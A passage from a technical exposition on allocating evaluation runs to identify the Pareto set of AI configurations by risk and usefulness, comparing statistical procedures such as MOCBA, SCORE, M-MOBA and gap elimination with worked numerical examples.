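The lower bound on the rate of decay holds because k must at least escape the dominator it is least likely to escape. The upper bound treats the escapes as independent. One lucky score for k can let it escape several dominators at once, so escaping them all is likelier than independence would suggest, and the error decays no faster than this bound. The rate for the whole evaluation is the slower of the worst-case rate over the dominated configurations and the rate of the slowest exclusion error.

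The true exponent can equal either bound. E escapes B most easily on usefulness, where the gap is 2 points and the exponent is 0.0004x. Escaping C is far harder, with an exponent of 0.0261x on either measure. The bounds for escaping both are therefore 0.0261x and 0.0265x. If E looks more useful than C, it will normally look more useful than B too, so escaping B adds nothing to the exponent and the lower bound is exact.

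Suppose we add a configuration F with a risk of 0.27 and a usefulness of 0.60. Both B and C dominate it. F is most likely to appear undominated by B through an error in estimated usefulness (0.0004x), and undominated by C through an error in estimated risk (0.0005x). Risk and usefulness are measured in separate runs, so a single chance error can't cause both mistakes. The bounds are 0.0005x and 0.0009x, and this time the upper one is exact.

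### Phantom Pareto systems

With two measures, the exact value can be found using fictitious configurations called *phantom Pareto systems*. When the Pareto members are listed in order of risk, one phantom goes between each neighbouring pair, with the risk of the riskier neighbour and the usefulness of the less useful one. One more phantom at each end imposes a condition on only one measure. *Phantom Pareto Systems for Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection* (Applegate, Hunter and colleagues, 2017) defines phantoms by the property that, if the Pareto members' scores were known, a dominated candidate would wrongly enter the set exactly when it appeared to dominate a phantom.

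A, B and C produce four phantoms. The last three columns show how fast the probability of reaching each phantom falls for D, E and F, as a multiple of x.

| Phantom | Risk no higher than | Usefulness no lower than | D | E | F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below A | 0.05 | any | 0.0298 | 0.2187 | 0.1048 |
| Between A and B | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.0019 | 0.1116 | 0.0373 |
| Between B and C | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.0017 | 0.0265 | 0.0009 |
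| Above C | any | 0.75 | 0.0331 | 0.0261 | 0.0261 |

The smallest entry in each column is the rate at which the probability of wrongly including that configuration decays. D is most likely to be wrongly included because it appears more useful than B. To dominate the phantom with C's risk and B's usefulness, F must appear both less risky than C and more useful than B, so its entry for that phantom is a sum. The adding rule applies again because a missed dominance can be treated as a false dominance over a phantom.

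Feldman and Hunter prove that, with two measures, the construction still works when noise in the Pareto members' own scores changes their order. If B and C swap places on risk alone, B becomes both riskier and less useful than C, so C appears to dominate it, which is an exclusion error already included in the analysis. The decay rate of the whole evaluation is therefore the smaller of the slowest rate at which the probability of one Pareto member appearing to dominate another decays and the slowest such rate for a dominated candidate appearing to dominate a phantom. For the original five configurations, these are 0.0147x (A appearing to dominate B) and 0.0017x (D appearing to dominate a phantom), so the rate for the whole evaluation is 0.0017x. Feldman and Hunter don't need a separate term for D wrongly excluding B, since D would have to beat B on both measures to exclude it but on only one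 to be wrongly included itself.

The best division of runs can be calculated from the exact rates. If each configuration's runs are split evenly between the two measures, the slowest rate is highest when B and D each get about 46 percent of the runs and A, C and E each get about 3 percent. This division slightly more than doubles the slowest rate, from 0.00017 to 0.00038 per run.

### Three or more measures

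The argument about swapped neighbours fails with a third measure. Two Pareto members can then swap order on one measure while each keeps an advantage over the other on another measure, which moves the phantoms without causing an exclusion error.

Applegate and colleagues give an example in which lower is better on all three measures. The Pareto members score (2, 2.5, 5) and (5, 3, 2), and a dominated candidate scores (6, 5.3, 8). All scores have a variance of 1, and the three candidates share the runs equally. One phantom requires only that the candidate reach 2.5 on the second measure, which gives a decay rate of 0.653. But the candidate is most likely to match the first member on that measure when both are estimated at about 3.9. The second member, at 3, still dominates the candidate then, so the candidate is not misclassified. It must also beat the second member on some measure, most likely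 the first, where the gap is only 1. This adds 0.083 to the rate. The true rate is 0.737, so the phantom calculation underestimates how fast the error becomes rare.

Applegate and colleagues calculate exactly how fast wrongful inclusion becomes rare by considering every way it can happen. A dominated candidate enters the estimated Pareto set only if it appears to beat each Pareto member on at least one measure. With d measures and p Pareto members, there are d^p ways to choose one such measure for each member. Each way has its own decay rate, found by solving a small optimisation problem, and the slowest rate determines how fast the probability of wrongful inclusion falls. The result also allows for correlated measures.

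With three measures and 30 candidates, 10 of them in the Pareto set, there are 20 × 3¹⁰ rates to compute, or about 1.18 million. A procedure that updates its allocation after every few runs would have to repeat the whole calculation each time, so practical rules use phantoms as an approximation.

### When most candidates are dominated

Feldman and Hunter also study how the best division changes as the number of candidates r grows and the Pareto set stays the same size. Each Pareto member's share shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, while each dominated candidate's share and the decay rate both shrink in proportion to 1/r.

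A simplified version shows where the square root comes from. Let p Pareto members each get a share s, let m dominated candidates split the rest equally, and suppose all gaps and variances are alike. By the normal formula, the decay rate of each inclusion error is proportional to

1 / ( 1/s + m/(1 − ps) ).

The first term in the denominator is the noise from the Pareto member, and the second is the noise from the dominated candidate. The best compromise is s = 1/(p + √(pm)). With 3 Pareto members and 100 dominated candidates, each member gets 4.9 percent of the runs and each dominated candidate gets 0.85 percent. Pareto members get more because a run on one makes its comparison with every candidate it excludes from the Pareto set more precise, whereas a run on a dominated candidate helps classify only that candidate.

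The same imbalance explains why, in the limit, the best division of runs depends only on wrongful inclusion, a result Feldman and Hunter call perhaps surprising. The decay rates of errors between Pareto members are proportional to those members' shares of the runs, so these rates fall like 1/√r. The decay rates of inclusion errors fall like 1/r, so when r is large, inclusion errors become rare much more slowly. The Pareto members get so many runs that their scores are practically known, and the remaining uncertainty is in the scores of the other configurations.

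The proof assumes that scores are normally distributed and that dominated candidates are spread fairly evenly behind the Pareto set without getting arbitrarily close to it. It also requires a long list of candidates, and how long depends on the candidates. On one test problem with 100 candidates, 9 of them in the Pareto set, Feldman and Hunter found that exclusion errors still accounted for about three-quarters of the weight in determining the best shares. The limit is a poor approximation for a handful of AI configurations. With 3 Pareto members and 2 dominated candidates, the simplified formula gives each member 18 percent and each dominated candidate 22 percent, the reverse of the pattern in the limit.

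Dividing runs equally also does worst when there are many candidates. On randomly generated problems with two measures, Feldman and Hunter found that the best division achieved on average about 4 times the decay rate of an equal one with 20 candidates, 20 times with 100 and nearly 80 times with 500. In a three-candidate problem with three measures, Applegate and colleagues found that equal division reduced the decay rate by only 9 percent compared with the best division.

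### Correlated scores

So far, each configuration's risk and usefulness scores have come from separate runs. A single run can also produce both, for example when an evaluator scores an agent's work on a task for completion and for hazardous actions. The errors in the two scores can then be correlated.

Let ρ be the correlation between looking safer and looking more useful. For a false dominance that needs two flips, Feldman and Hunter's normal formula, written for x runs per configuration, gives a decay rate of

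x(u₁² − 2ρu₁u₂ + u₂²) / (2(1 − ρ²)),

where u₁ and u₂ are the true gaps divided by the standard deviation of the difference between single runs. (It assumes the same ρ for both configurations and similar variances.) With ρ = 0 this is the sum of the separate rates. A positive ρ makes false dominance easier, because the luck that flips one ordering tends to flip the other. For D falsely dominating B, the exponent drops from 0.0036x to about 0.0026x at ρ = 0.4 and rises to about 0.0060x at ρ = −0.4. When ρ is large and one gap is much smaller than the other, the larger flip brings the smaller with it and only the larger gap counts.

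AI evaluations could easily produce a negative ρ. An easy batch of tasks would raise a capable system's success on both hazardous and legitimate work, making it look less safe and more useful. Such errors rarely make one configuration falsely appear to dominate another.

The exponent for D's wrongful inclusion doesn't change with ρ, since it depends on one flip, but the probability at a given budget does. At 200 runs per measure, B's dominance over D goes undetected between 21 percent of the time, if the two flips coincide as often as possible, and 40 percent, if they never coincide.

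Ignoring correlation when dividing the runs among candidates moderately slows the decay in misclassification. Feldman and Hunter generated ten problems with correlations from −0.81 to 0.80 and solved for the best shares as if every correlation were zero. The resulting decay rates were on average 19 percent below the best possible with 20 candidates and 9 percent below with 100. On a 25-candidate problem with three measures, Applegate and colleagues found that ignoring correlation had only a minor effect on the actual frequency of misclassification.

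### What a decay rate leaves out at a few hundred runs

For one comparison on one measure, Glynn and Juneja prove that exp(−R × n) is an upper limit on the error probability at any number of runs, but the limit can be loose. At 200 runs per configuration, the limit on the chance that D looks safer than B is 68 percent, while the normal approximation gives 19 percent. Using the limit to plan for a 5 percent error on that comparison would call for 1,550 runs per configuration, when about 700 would be enough.

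Decay rates can also rank errors in the wrong order of likelihood when there are few runs. At 200 runs per measure, F enters the estimated set in about one evaluation in ten and D in more than one in three, although F's exponent of 0.0009x is little more than half of D's 0.0017x, which would suggest that F is the more likely error. F enters only if two modest chance errors occur together, while D enters after one, and with few runs this matters more than the size of the gaps. F becomes the more likely error only beyond about 2,000 runs per configuration on each measure.

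The same problem affects the best division of runs, the one that maximises the slowest decay rate. Suppose an evaluator with 2,000 runs in total knew the true scores of the original five configurations and used this division. B and D would get about 460 runs each per measure, and A, C and E about 30 each. By the normal approximation, the probability of false selection would be roughly 44 percent, compared with 36 percent for an equal division. D is easier to classify than before, but 30 runs are too few to place A, C and E reliably. With 10,000 runs, the same shares reduce the probability to a little over 1 percent, compared with nearly 6 percent for an equal division. Feldman and Hunter warn that their optimal division may not be the best at a finite budget, and in their tests with 100 candidates several methods performed similarly.

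Some guarantees do hold at a finite budget. Xue and colleagues prove that their adaptive procedure, given a large enough budget B, returns the wrong Pareto set with probability at most

2K²d exp(−B / (256 L H)),

for K configurations and d measures, where H measures how hard and costly the configurations are to tell apart and L is a constant of the procedure. With five configurations and two measures the factor in front is 100. The bound therefore stays above 1, and excludes nothing, until the budget passes about 1,180 times L × H.

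All the best shares above depend on the true scores, so a procedure that works in stages can only steer its runs towards estimated best shares. *Large Deviations in Ranking and Selection* (Li and Wan, 2026) shows for the single-winner problem that this steering can eliminate the exponential decay in error probability that it is meant to speed up. With success-or-failure scores, even with only two alternatives, any procedure that eventually finds the winner, and whose shares converge to the best ones whatever the true scores are, has a decay rate of exactly zero. Its error probability still falls to zero, but more slowly than any exponential.

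In Li and Wan's explanation, early bad luck can make the data resemble a different set of scores, with a different winner. The procedure then divides its runs as would be best for those scores, which may leave some alternative with very few. If correcting the mistake depends on those few runs, a little more bad luck is enough to preserve it. Li and Wan prove that the decay rate is zero precisely when the bad luck needed to sustain such a mistake can be arbitrarily small.

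They analyse only one measure, so the result may not carry over unchanged to Pareto sets, though it is hard to see why adding a second measure would remove the problem. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves exponential error bounds for its adaptive method when there are only two candidates or when every candidate belongs to the Pareto set. In the usual case, where some candidates belong to the set and others are dominated, it proves only a polynomial bound, which falls like a power of the number of runs. This is an upper bound on the error, so the method may do better in practice.

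Li and Wan restore exponential decay by reserving a fixed fraction of the budget for equal sampling. With three or more alternatives, this mixture can achieve faster decay than spending the whole budget equally. The number of reserved runs must grow with the budget, so a pilot of twenty runs per configuration does not meet the condition, however large the evaluation that follows.

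## Rules for dividing a fixed budget among configurations

The best shares depend on the true scores, which an evaluator doesn't know, so practical rules work in rounds. They differ mainly in how they choose which configurations to run next. MOCBA computes upper limits on the two kinds of error and adds runs where they will lower those limits. SCORE estimates which division has the fastest decay rate and samples accordingly. M-MOBA chooses the configuration whose next batch of runs is most likely to change the estimated Pareto set.

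These rules assume that every trial gives a result on every measure, so a trial of an AI configuration is a pair of runs, one on a hazardous item and one on a legitimate item. To compare the rules, suppose an evaluator has run 200 pairs on each of configurations A to E, the observed rates equal the true ones, and the budget allows 100 more pairs.

### MOCBA

The 2004 version by Lee and colleagues requires as input the number of configurations in the Pareto set, K, along with a pilot size, a batch size, a budget and a target. Each configuration's index is the sum, over its rivals, of the probability that the rival dominates it.

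1. Run every configuration the same small number of times.
2. Compute the indices and put the K configurations with the lowest values in the estimated set.
3. Stop if every index in the set is below the target or the budget is spent.
4. For each configuration on the list, calculate how much one more batch would lower the total index of the set. This calculation assumes that the averages stay where they are and only their standard errors shrink.
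5. Give the batch to the configuration with the largest reduction, or split it among the best few in proportion, and return to step 2.

In the example, the indices of A, B and C add up to 0.056, and most of that is the probability that D dominates B. Another 100 pairs would lower the total to 0.046 if they went to D and to 0.039 if they went to B. They go to B, which lowers the total more because B's scores also affect its comparisons with A and C. The procedure doesn't include a measure of how certain it is that D is dominated, because K is known to be 3 and selecting A, B and C therefore excludes D.

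In the test with five designs, the "optimal" division needed 400 trials and an equal division needed 550. Although MOCBA had to estimate the means, it stopped after an average of 297 trials over 20 repetitions. Lee and colleagues suggest that it beat the "optimal" division because it could use earlier results to direct later trials.

That may be part of the reason, but the stopping rule probably matters too. MOCBA stops when its *estimated* index is low enough, so it stops early if chance makes the gaps look wide. The 20 totals ranged from 39 to 638 trials. In the repetition that stopped at 39, three of the five designs had only five trials each. The standard deviation of a single trial was 9, so an average of five trials would typically be off by about 4, as much as the largest gap between any two designs on the first measure. Lee and colleagues don't report how often the returned set was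 correct, so the 297 is evidence only of speed. The same applies to their larger test with 25 designs, in which MOCBA needed about half as many trials as equal sampling to reach the same estimated target.

Later versions of MOCBA estimate the size of the Pareto set. Lee and colleagues set out the rules in 2006, and the same team's journal version (Goldsman, Chew and colleagues, 2010) derives the budget shares assuming an arbitrarily large budget. These versions normally build the set using the index ψ with a cut-off of 0.5, and use the two sums described earlier as upper limits on the probabilities of wrongful exclusion and inclusion.

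In the example, these limits are 0.34 and 0.055, and nearly all of the 0.34 comes from D. When judged by the true scores, D was the main source of wrongful inclusion. MOCBA instead uses the data, which place D outside the set, so it counts the chance that D belongs inside as a wrongful exclusion.

The 2006 rules divide the runs by assigning configurations one of two roles. A configuration outside the set has the dominated role. The procedure pairs it with the rival most likely to dominate it and compares the two only on the measure where the rival's lead is least certain. A member of the set has the dominating role if it is the rival in at least one such pair.

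For a dominated configuration l paired with j, the weight is

α_l = (σ_l² + σ_j²/ρ) / δ²,

where σ² is the variance of a single run, δ is the observed gap, and ρ is the number of runs j has had divided by the number l has had. Small gaps and noisy scores therefore attract runs. For a dominating configuration d, the weight is

α_d = √( Σ (σ_d²/σ_i²) α_i² ),

summed over the dominated configurations i paired with d. If m similar configurations are paired with d, its weight is √m times theirs, because each run on d helps with all m comparisons. Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares.

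D is paired with B on usefulness, where the gap is 4 points, so its weight is (0.2436 + 0.2356)/0.04², or about 300. E is paired with C, which leads by 15 points, so E's weight is 19. B's weight is about 295 and C's is about 17. D therefore gets 48 percent of the budget, B gets 47 percent, and E and C get 3 percent each. A gets none because no configuration outside the set is paired with it.

The next round raises the total from 1,000 pairs to 1,100 and multiplies it by these shares to get targets. D's target is 523 pairs and B's is 514. The other three configurations have already had far more than their targets, so they get nothing. With a cap of 50 pairs per configuration per round, B and D get 50 each. The procedure then recomputes everything, including the roles, and continues until both error limits are small enough or the budget runs out.

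These shares are close to the best division, except that A should get about 3 percent. Feldman and Hunter point out that MOCBA's formulas can give a configuration no runs, and a division with a zero share has a decay rate of zero. In practice, A keeps its pilot runs and may get more if the estimates change and another configuration is paired with it.

### SCORE and MO-SCORE

SCORE (sampling criteria for optimization using rate estimators) is Feldman and Hunter's shortcut to the best division for two measures. It treats the Pareto members' scores as known, as they nearly are when the list is long, so only a dominated candidate's own noise matters. The *score* of a dominated candidate measures how far its estimates would have to move to put it in the set. If its two measures are uncorrelated, the score is

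S = min ½ [ (excess risk)²/σ_r² + (missing usefulness)²/σ_u² ],

where the minimum is over the phantom Pareto systems and the excess and shortfall count only when they are positive. Apart from the factor of one half, this is the squared distance to the frontier in units of the candidate's own noise. Correlation adds a cross term.

SCORE then divides the dominated candidates' part of the budget among them in inverse proportion to their scores. In the example, D's shortest way into the set is to gain 4 points of usefulness, so its score is ½ × 0.04²/0.2436, or about 0.0033. E would need to gain 15 points, and its score is 0.047. SCORE therefore gives D about 14 times as many runs as E, while MOCBA gives it about 16 times as many.

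The Pareto members' shares have no such simple formula. SCORE finds them by maximising the slowest decay rate over only some of the possible errors. These are all the ways one member could falsely dominate another, plus errors involving the one or two dominated candidates closest to each phantom. The size of the problem then depends on the number of Pareto members, not the total number of candidates. For the five configurations, SCORE gives about 46 percent each to B and D and 3 percent each to A, C and E, which matches the best division to the nearest percent.

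Feldman and Hunter use these shares inside a loop. The inputs are a pilot size of at least two, a batch size and a minimum share. After the pilot, the procedure estimates the means, variances and correlations and computes the shares. It then picks candidates for the next batch at random, using the shares as probabilities. The 100 extra pairs would therefore go mostly to B and D, with about three for each of the others. Any candidate that has fallen below the minimum share gets an extra run. The loop has no stopping rule of its own, so it continues until the budget is used up.

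MO-SCORE, by Applegate and colleagues, extends the method to three or more measures. Phantoms are hard to locate when there are more than two measures, so MO-SCORE uses a separate algorithm to find them. The procedure again keeps only the errors that look most likely. The pilot must have more trials than measures. A faster version, iMO-SCORE, treats the measures as independent, which replaces many small optimisation problems with simple sums.

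### M-MOBA

MOCBA and SCORE both derive their shares for a very large budget. *A New Myopic Sequential Sampling Algorithm for Multi-Objective Problems* (Branke and Zhang, 2015) instead presents M-MOBA (myopic multi-objective budget allocation), which considers only the next batch of trials and assigns it no value if it leaves the estimated set unchanged. After a pilot of at least five trials per candidate, M-MOBA computes for each candidate the probability that τ more trials on it alone would change the estimated set. It gives the batch to the candidate with the highest probability and repeats the process until the budget is spent.

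The calculation holds the other candidates' averages fixed. If a configuration has had n trials, its average after τ more will differ from the current one by an amount with standard deviation

σ √( τ / (n(n + τ)) ).

M-MOBA uses Student's t distribution for this change because the variance is estimated. After 200 runs, the normal distribution gives almost the same result.

For D with τ = 100, observed risk will typically move by 1.5 points and observed usefulness by 2.0. D stays dominated as long as its risk remains above B's 0.12 and its usefulness below B's 0.62. These conditions hold with probabilities 0.980 and 0.976, so the set changes with probability 1 − 0.980 × 0.976, or about 4.3 percent.

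B is in the set, and D would no longer be dominated if B's risk rose above D's 0.15 or its usefulness fell below D's 0.58. The probability of that is about 3.3 percent. For A, C and E, the probability of any change is practically zero. D therefore gets all 100 pairs. D's chance of changing the set in the following batch then drops to about 0.4 percent, so B is next.

A batch of one, which Branke and Zhang use in their tests, would not work here. After 200 pass-or-fail runs, a single result moves an observed rate by less than half a percentage point. The estimated set would change soonest if B succeeded on eight hazardous items in a row. With any shorter batch, the true probability of a change is zero for every configuration, so M-MOBA would have no basis for choosing among them.

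Branke and Zhang ran into a similar problem with continuous scores. In a test with 16 designs, M-MOBA stopped improving after about 1,000 trials, because the probabilities became too small for the software to tell apart and every further trial went to the first design on the list. They fixed this by calculating the probabilities as if each batch contained ten trials, while still running only one, and by dividing trials equally whenever all the probabilities came out as zero. An evaluator with pass-or-fail scores would have to base the calculation on a batch of more than ten trials.

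A variant, M-MOBA-HV, replaces the probability of a change in membership with the expected change in hypervolume. Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues describe this change as counting both area gained and area lost, so a shift in a member's scores matters even if the set stays the same. In the example, the choice changes to C. With risk 1 and usefulness 0 as the reference point, 100 more pairs on C would change the area by about 0.012 on average, compared with 0.005 for A, 0.003 for B and less than 0.0001 for D or E.

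C comes first because it has the highest usefulness, which sets the height of the dominated area for all risks from 0.25 to 1. C is almost certainly in the Pareto set, but its exact scores matter to anyone choosing from the set. This variant would therefore better serve a developer misled by a lucky risk estimate for C, as in the earlier example. It would not help an evaluator find out whether D belongs in the set.

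| Rule | Where the next 100 pairs go |
| --- | --- |
| MOCBA, 2004 version | all to B |
| MOCBA, 2006 rules | 50 to B, 50 to D |
| SCORE | about 46 each to B and D, about 3 each to A, C and E |
| M-MOBA | all to D |
| M-MOBA-HV | all to C |

### Learning from similar configurations

All these rules estimate each configuration from its own runs alone. That wastes information when configurations are closely related, for example when they share a model and differ only in the threshold of a safety filter. Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues use *stochastic kriging*, a statistical model that lets each candidate's estimate draw on its neighbours'. It treats the result of a run as

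overall average + deviation of this candidate + noise of this run,

and assumes that candidates with similar settings have similar deviations. The correlation between two candidates' deviations falls as the distance between their settings grows. The model estimates from the data how quickly it falls.

Suppose one filter setting had no successes in 20 hazardous runs, while a neighbouring setting had an observed risk of 0.12 over 400 runs. Suppose also that settings of this kind have an average risk of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10, that the two settings' deviations from this average have a correlation of 0.9, and that a single run's outcome has a variance of about 0.1. The first setting's observed risk is zero, but its kriging estimate is about 0.09 with the neighbour's data and 0.05 without it.

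Rojas Gonzalez and colleagues also use the model to decide where to sample. One of their two criteria calculates how much the hypervolume changes when a candidate's observed average is replaced with its kriging estimate. The other uses the distance between the average and the estimate. A large difference suggests that the candidate needs more runs, and the difference shrinks as runs accumulate. In their experiments with two measures, the method did better than equal allocation and an established adaptive algorithm. The competing algorithms also improved when they used kriging estimates, so part of the benefit comes from the better estimates rather than the new sampling rule.

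Kriging needs a meaningful distance between configurations. A filter threshold or a token limit provides one, but the distance between two base models or two differently worded prompts is much less obvious. Kriging also assumes that scores change smoothly with the settings. If a small change in a prompt suddenly lets most hazardous requests through, kriging will underestimate the risk of that configuration because its neighbours are safe.

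### How the rules compare in tests

Feldman and Hunter first compared the rules as if the true scores were known, using ten random two-measure problems of each size. The table gives the average decay rate per run, in units of 0.0001.

| Candidates | Best division | SCORE | MOCBA | Equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 0.04 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 13.0 | 11.3 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| 500 | 1.65 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
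| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.009 |

SCORE achieves 86 to 96 percent of the best rate. With 1,000 candidates, calculating the shares once took 0.13 seconds for SCORE, 1.7 seconds for MOCBA and 18 minutes for the best division. The difference in speed hardly matters for five AI configurations, because their test runs take far longer than any of these calculations.

MOCBA's poor decay rates are a weak guide to how it performs in use. A single candidate with a zero share reduces the decay rate for the whole problem to zero, which may explain why MOCBA did worse than an equal division with 20 candidates. When Feldman and Hunter ran the procedures in rounds, with estimated scores, the differences mostly disappeared, and SCORE, MOCBA and M-MOBA misclassified similar percentages of candidates. Their problems had 100 candidates, nine of them in the Pareto set in the case they show in detail, and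 they repeated each test 10,000 times. MOCBA was particularly good at avoiding wrongful exclusions but weaker at avoiding wrongful inclusions. M-MOBA was at a disadvantage because the tests used batches of 20 and it had to give each batch to a single candidate.

Branke and Zhang's comparison also found little difference between the rules. With three designs, M-MOBA identified the correct set about as often as MOCBA. With 16 designs and up to 4,000 trials, the repaired M-MOBA matched MOCBA at small budgets and did slightly worse at larger ones. But they had to read MOCBA's results off a published graph, and M-MOBA did better than MOCBA in a later rerun of the same problem with the original MOCBA code. Both rules did much better than equal division on the 16-design problem.

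For three or more measures, Applegate and colleagues compared MO-SCORE with newer versions of MOCBA. Li, Liu and others proposed three of these, MOCBA\*, MOCBA# and MOCBA+, in 2018. All three use upper and lower bounds on the probability of misclassification and set the budget shares to maximize its guaranteed decay rate. The table gives median decay rates over ten random problems of each kind, in units of 0.00001. The "All phantoms" column gives results with every constraint kept, including those that MO-SCORE drops to save time.

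| Measures | Candidates | In Pareto set (median) | All phantoms | MO-SCORE | iMO-SCORE | MOCBA+ | Equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 250 | 31 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 50 | 21 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 12.5 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 30 | 7.4 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The table favours MO-SCORE because it uses the phantom approximation to the decay rate, which MO-SCORE is designed to maximise. Even so, MO-SCORE's lead over MOCBA+ is large, and for the problems with 250 candidates MOCBA+ took more than an hour to compute one set of shares, while MO-SCORE took a second. MOCBA# did better on short lists. With ten candidates, five of them in the Pareto set, it reached 98 percent of the best decay rate and MO-SCORE reached 97 percent, but MOCBA# took nearly six minutes and MO-SCORE a few hundredths of a second.

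The gap again narrowed when the procedures had to estimate the scores. On a problem with 25 candidates and three measures, MO-SCORE and iMO-SCORE misclassified slightly less often than MOCBA+, which did slightly better than the 2010 version of MOCBA. At large budgets, the 2010 version eventually did worse than dividing the budget equally. Applegate and colleagues think both of its error limits had become too small for the computer to distinguish from zero, in which case the program by default divides the budget to prevent only wrongful exclusion. Errors were so rare by then that the worse division made almost no practical difference.

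In the tests, the Pareto set contained a larger share of the candidates when there were more measures: about 12 percent with three measures and 250 candidates, 42 percent with four measures and 50 candidates, and 60 percent with five measures and 50 candidates. This undermines SCORE's assumption that dominated candidates far outnumber Pareto members. A larger Pareto set also produces more phantoms. Problems with five measures and 2,000 randomly generated candidates had a median of 356 Pareto members and 5,618 phantoms, and iMO-SCORE took more than 13 minutes to compute one set of shares, while MOCBA took under two minutes. The number of candidates did not cause the delay, since iMO-SCORE took only about a second with five measures and 10,000 candidates when just ten were Pareto members. An evaluator who splits risk into cyber, biological and persuasion scores may end up with a Pareto set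 that excludes very few candidates, however good the allocation rule is.

### Bad starts, zero variances and ties

The published tests of these rules mostly use continuous scores and candidates without ties. Pass-or-fail tests of a handful of AI systems will often violate both conditions, and small pilot runs make the problem worse.

A's true risk is less than half of B's, but after 20 hazardous runs each, A's observed risk is at least as high as B's about 30 percent of the time. If B also looks more useful, A drops out of the estimated set. MOCBA then gives A many runs if the false gap is small, because the weight depends on one over the gap squared. But if chance makes the gap three times as wide, the weight falls to about a ninth, and A may stay wrongly excluded until the budget runs out.

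SCORE's minimum share should protect against this, but Feldman and Hunter set it at one hundred-millionth of the budget in their published experiments, as did Applegate and colleagues. Applegate and colleagues note that it never took effect, even with budgets of up to 75,000 trials. The experiments therefore show how SCORE performs after a pilot of five trials with essentially no protection. Given Li and Wan's result on early bad luck, an evaluator should set the minimum high enough to affect the allocation, for example at a fifth of what each configuration would get under equal division.

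A pilot can also produce an estimated variance of zero. A configuration with a true risk of 3 percent has a 54 percent chance of showing no successes in 20 hazardous runs, in which case its observed risk and the usual estimate of its variance are both zero. M-MOBA then treats the risk as exactly known, so no further hazardous run could change it under the model. SCORE divides by the variance, which puts the configuration infinitely far from any other risk score. If MOCBA compares two such configurations on risk, the gap and the variances are all zero, so the weight is zero divided by zero.

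A simple fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every count before computing variances. A configuration with no successes in 20 runs is then treated as having 1 in 22, or 4.5 percent, with a variance of about 0.043, which is high enough for it to receive more runs. The fix affects small pilots most and makes little difference after several hundred runs.

Ties cause the opposite problem by attracting too many runs. The sixth configuration from earlier has the same true risk as B, 0.12, and a lower usefulness of 0.55. If 25 of its 200 hazardous runs succeed, its observed risk is 0.125, and its MOCBA weight is (0.109 + 0.106)/0.005², or about 8,600, compared with 300 for D. This configuration and B would together get 98 percent of the runs, to measure a difference in risk that doesn't exist. M-MOBA also keeps choosing these two, because another 100 pairs on either would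 have more than a one-third chance of changing the estimated set, compared with 4 percent for D.

An evaluator can prevent this by choosing an indifference zone in advance, say 2 points of risk, and not trying to resolve gaps that appear smaller. Branke and Zhang mention an extension of MOCBA that includes such a zone. The drawback is that a zone of 2 points on each measure would also keep the rules from using budget to separate B from E on usefulness. That would do no harm here, because C rules out E by a much wider margin.

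## Dropping configurations once their status is clear

All the rules above can give more runs to any configuration at any time. Researchers who study bandits more often use *elimination*. An elimination procedure gives every configuration still in testing the same number of runs, then accepts one into the Pareto set or rejects it, and never tests that one again. The rest of the budget goes to the configurations that remain. The procedure doesn't have to estimate the best share of the budget for each configuration, but it needs a way to tell which configuration's status is clearest.

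### The classification gap

Auer, Chiang and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Front Identification from Stochastic Bandit Feedback*, introduced the margins that later work calls *classification gaps*. A configuration's gap is the difference that the data must resolve to place it inside or outside the Pareto set. To make higher better on both measures, replace risk with safety (1 minus risk). Then let

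- m(i, j) be j's smallest lead over i on any measure, which is positive only if j strictly dominates i;
- M(i, j) be i's largest lead over j on any measure, which equals −m(i, j).

For a dominated configuration, the gap comes from the rival that dominates it most clearly:

gap(i) = max m(i, j), over all rivals j.

B leads E by 28 points on safety but only 2 on usefulness, so m(E, B) is 0.02. C leads E by 15 points on both, so E's gap is 0.15.

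For a member of the Pareto set, the gap is the smallest value, over all rivals j, of the lesser of these two quantities:

M(i, j) and M(j, i)⁺ + g(j)⁺.

Here g(j) is the largest m(j, k) over j's rivals k, and the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero. M(i, j) is how much j would have to gain on every measure to dominate i. The second quantity is needed because i may be the only evidence that j is dominated. B leads D by 4 points on usefulness, so M(B, D) is 0.04. But M(D, B)⁺ is zero and g(D) is 0.03, which makes B's gap 0.03, the same as D's. B can't be dropped before D, because without B nothing would dominate D.

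| Configuration | Comparison that sets the gap | Gap | 1/gap² | Share of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 points safer than B | 0.07 | 204 | 8.1% |
| B | needed to rule out D | 0.03 | 1,111 | 43.9% |
| C | 13 points more useful than B | 0.13 | 59 | 2.3% |
| D | B leads by at least 3 points | 0.03 | 1,111 | 43.9% |
| E | C leads by 15 points | 0.15 | 44 | 1.8% |

Because halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, the number of runs each configuration needs is roughly proportional to 1/gap². The 1/gap² values sum to about 2,530, and B and D account for 88 percent of that total.

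The best division calculated earlier gave B and D 92 percent between them and A only 3. The gap rule gives A too much because it ignores variance. A succeeds on only 5 percent of hazardous runs, so its observed risk varies little, and a 7-point lead on risk is easier to confirm than a 7-point lead on usefulness. The rule also treats a point of risk and a point of usefulness as equal, so changing the scale of one measure can change the shares even though the Pareto set stays the same.

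### Elimination with a fixed budget

In *Bandit Pareto Set Identification*, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023) built the first bandit procedures for finding a Pareto set on a fixed budget. They call the method *empirical gap elimination*. With K configurations and a budget of T pairs of runs, one version works as follows.

1. In round r, bring every configuration still in testing up to n_r pairs.
2. Find which of them no other one strictly dominates in the data, and compute every gap from the observed scores.
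3. Remove the configuration with the largest gap. Accept it if nothing dominates it, and reject it otherwise.
4. Repeat until one configuration is left, and accept that one.

The targets are n_r = (T − K) / (c(K + 1 − r)), rounded up, where c = ½ + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/K. With 1,000 pairs and observed scores that match the true ones, the procedure drops the five configurations in this order.

| Round | Pairs per configuration so far | Largest gap | Decision |
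| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 112 | E, 0.15 | reject E |
| 2 | 140 | C, 0.13 | accept C |
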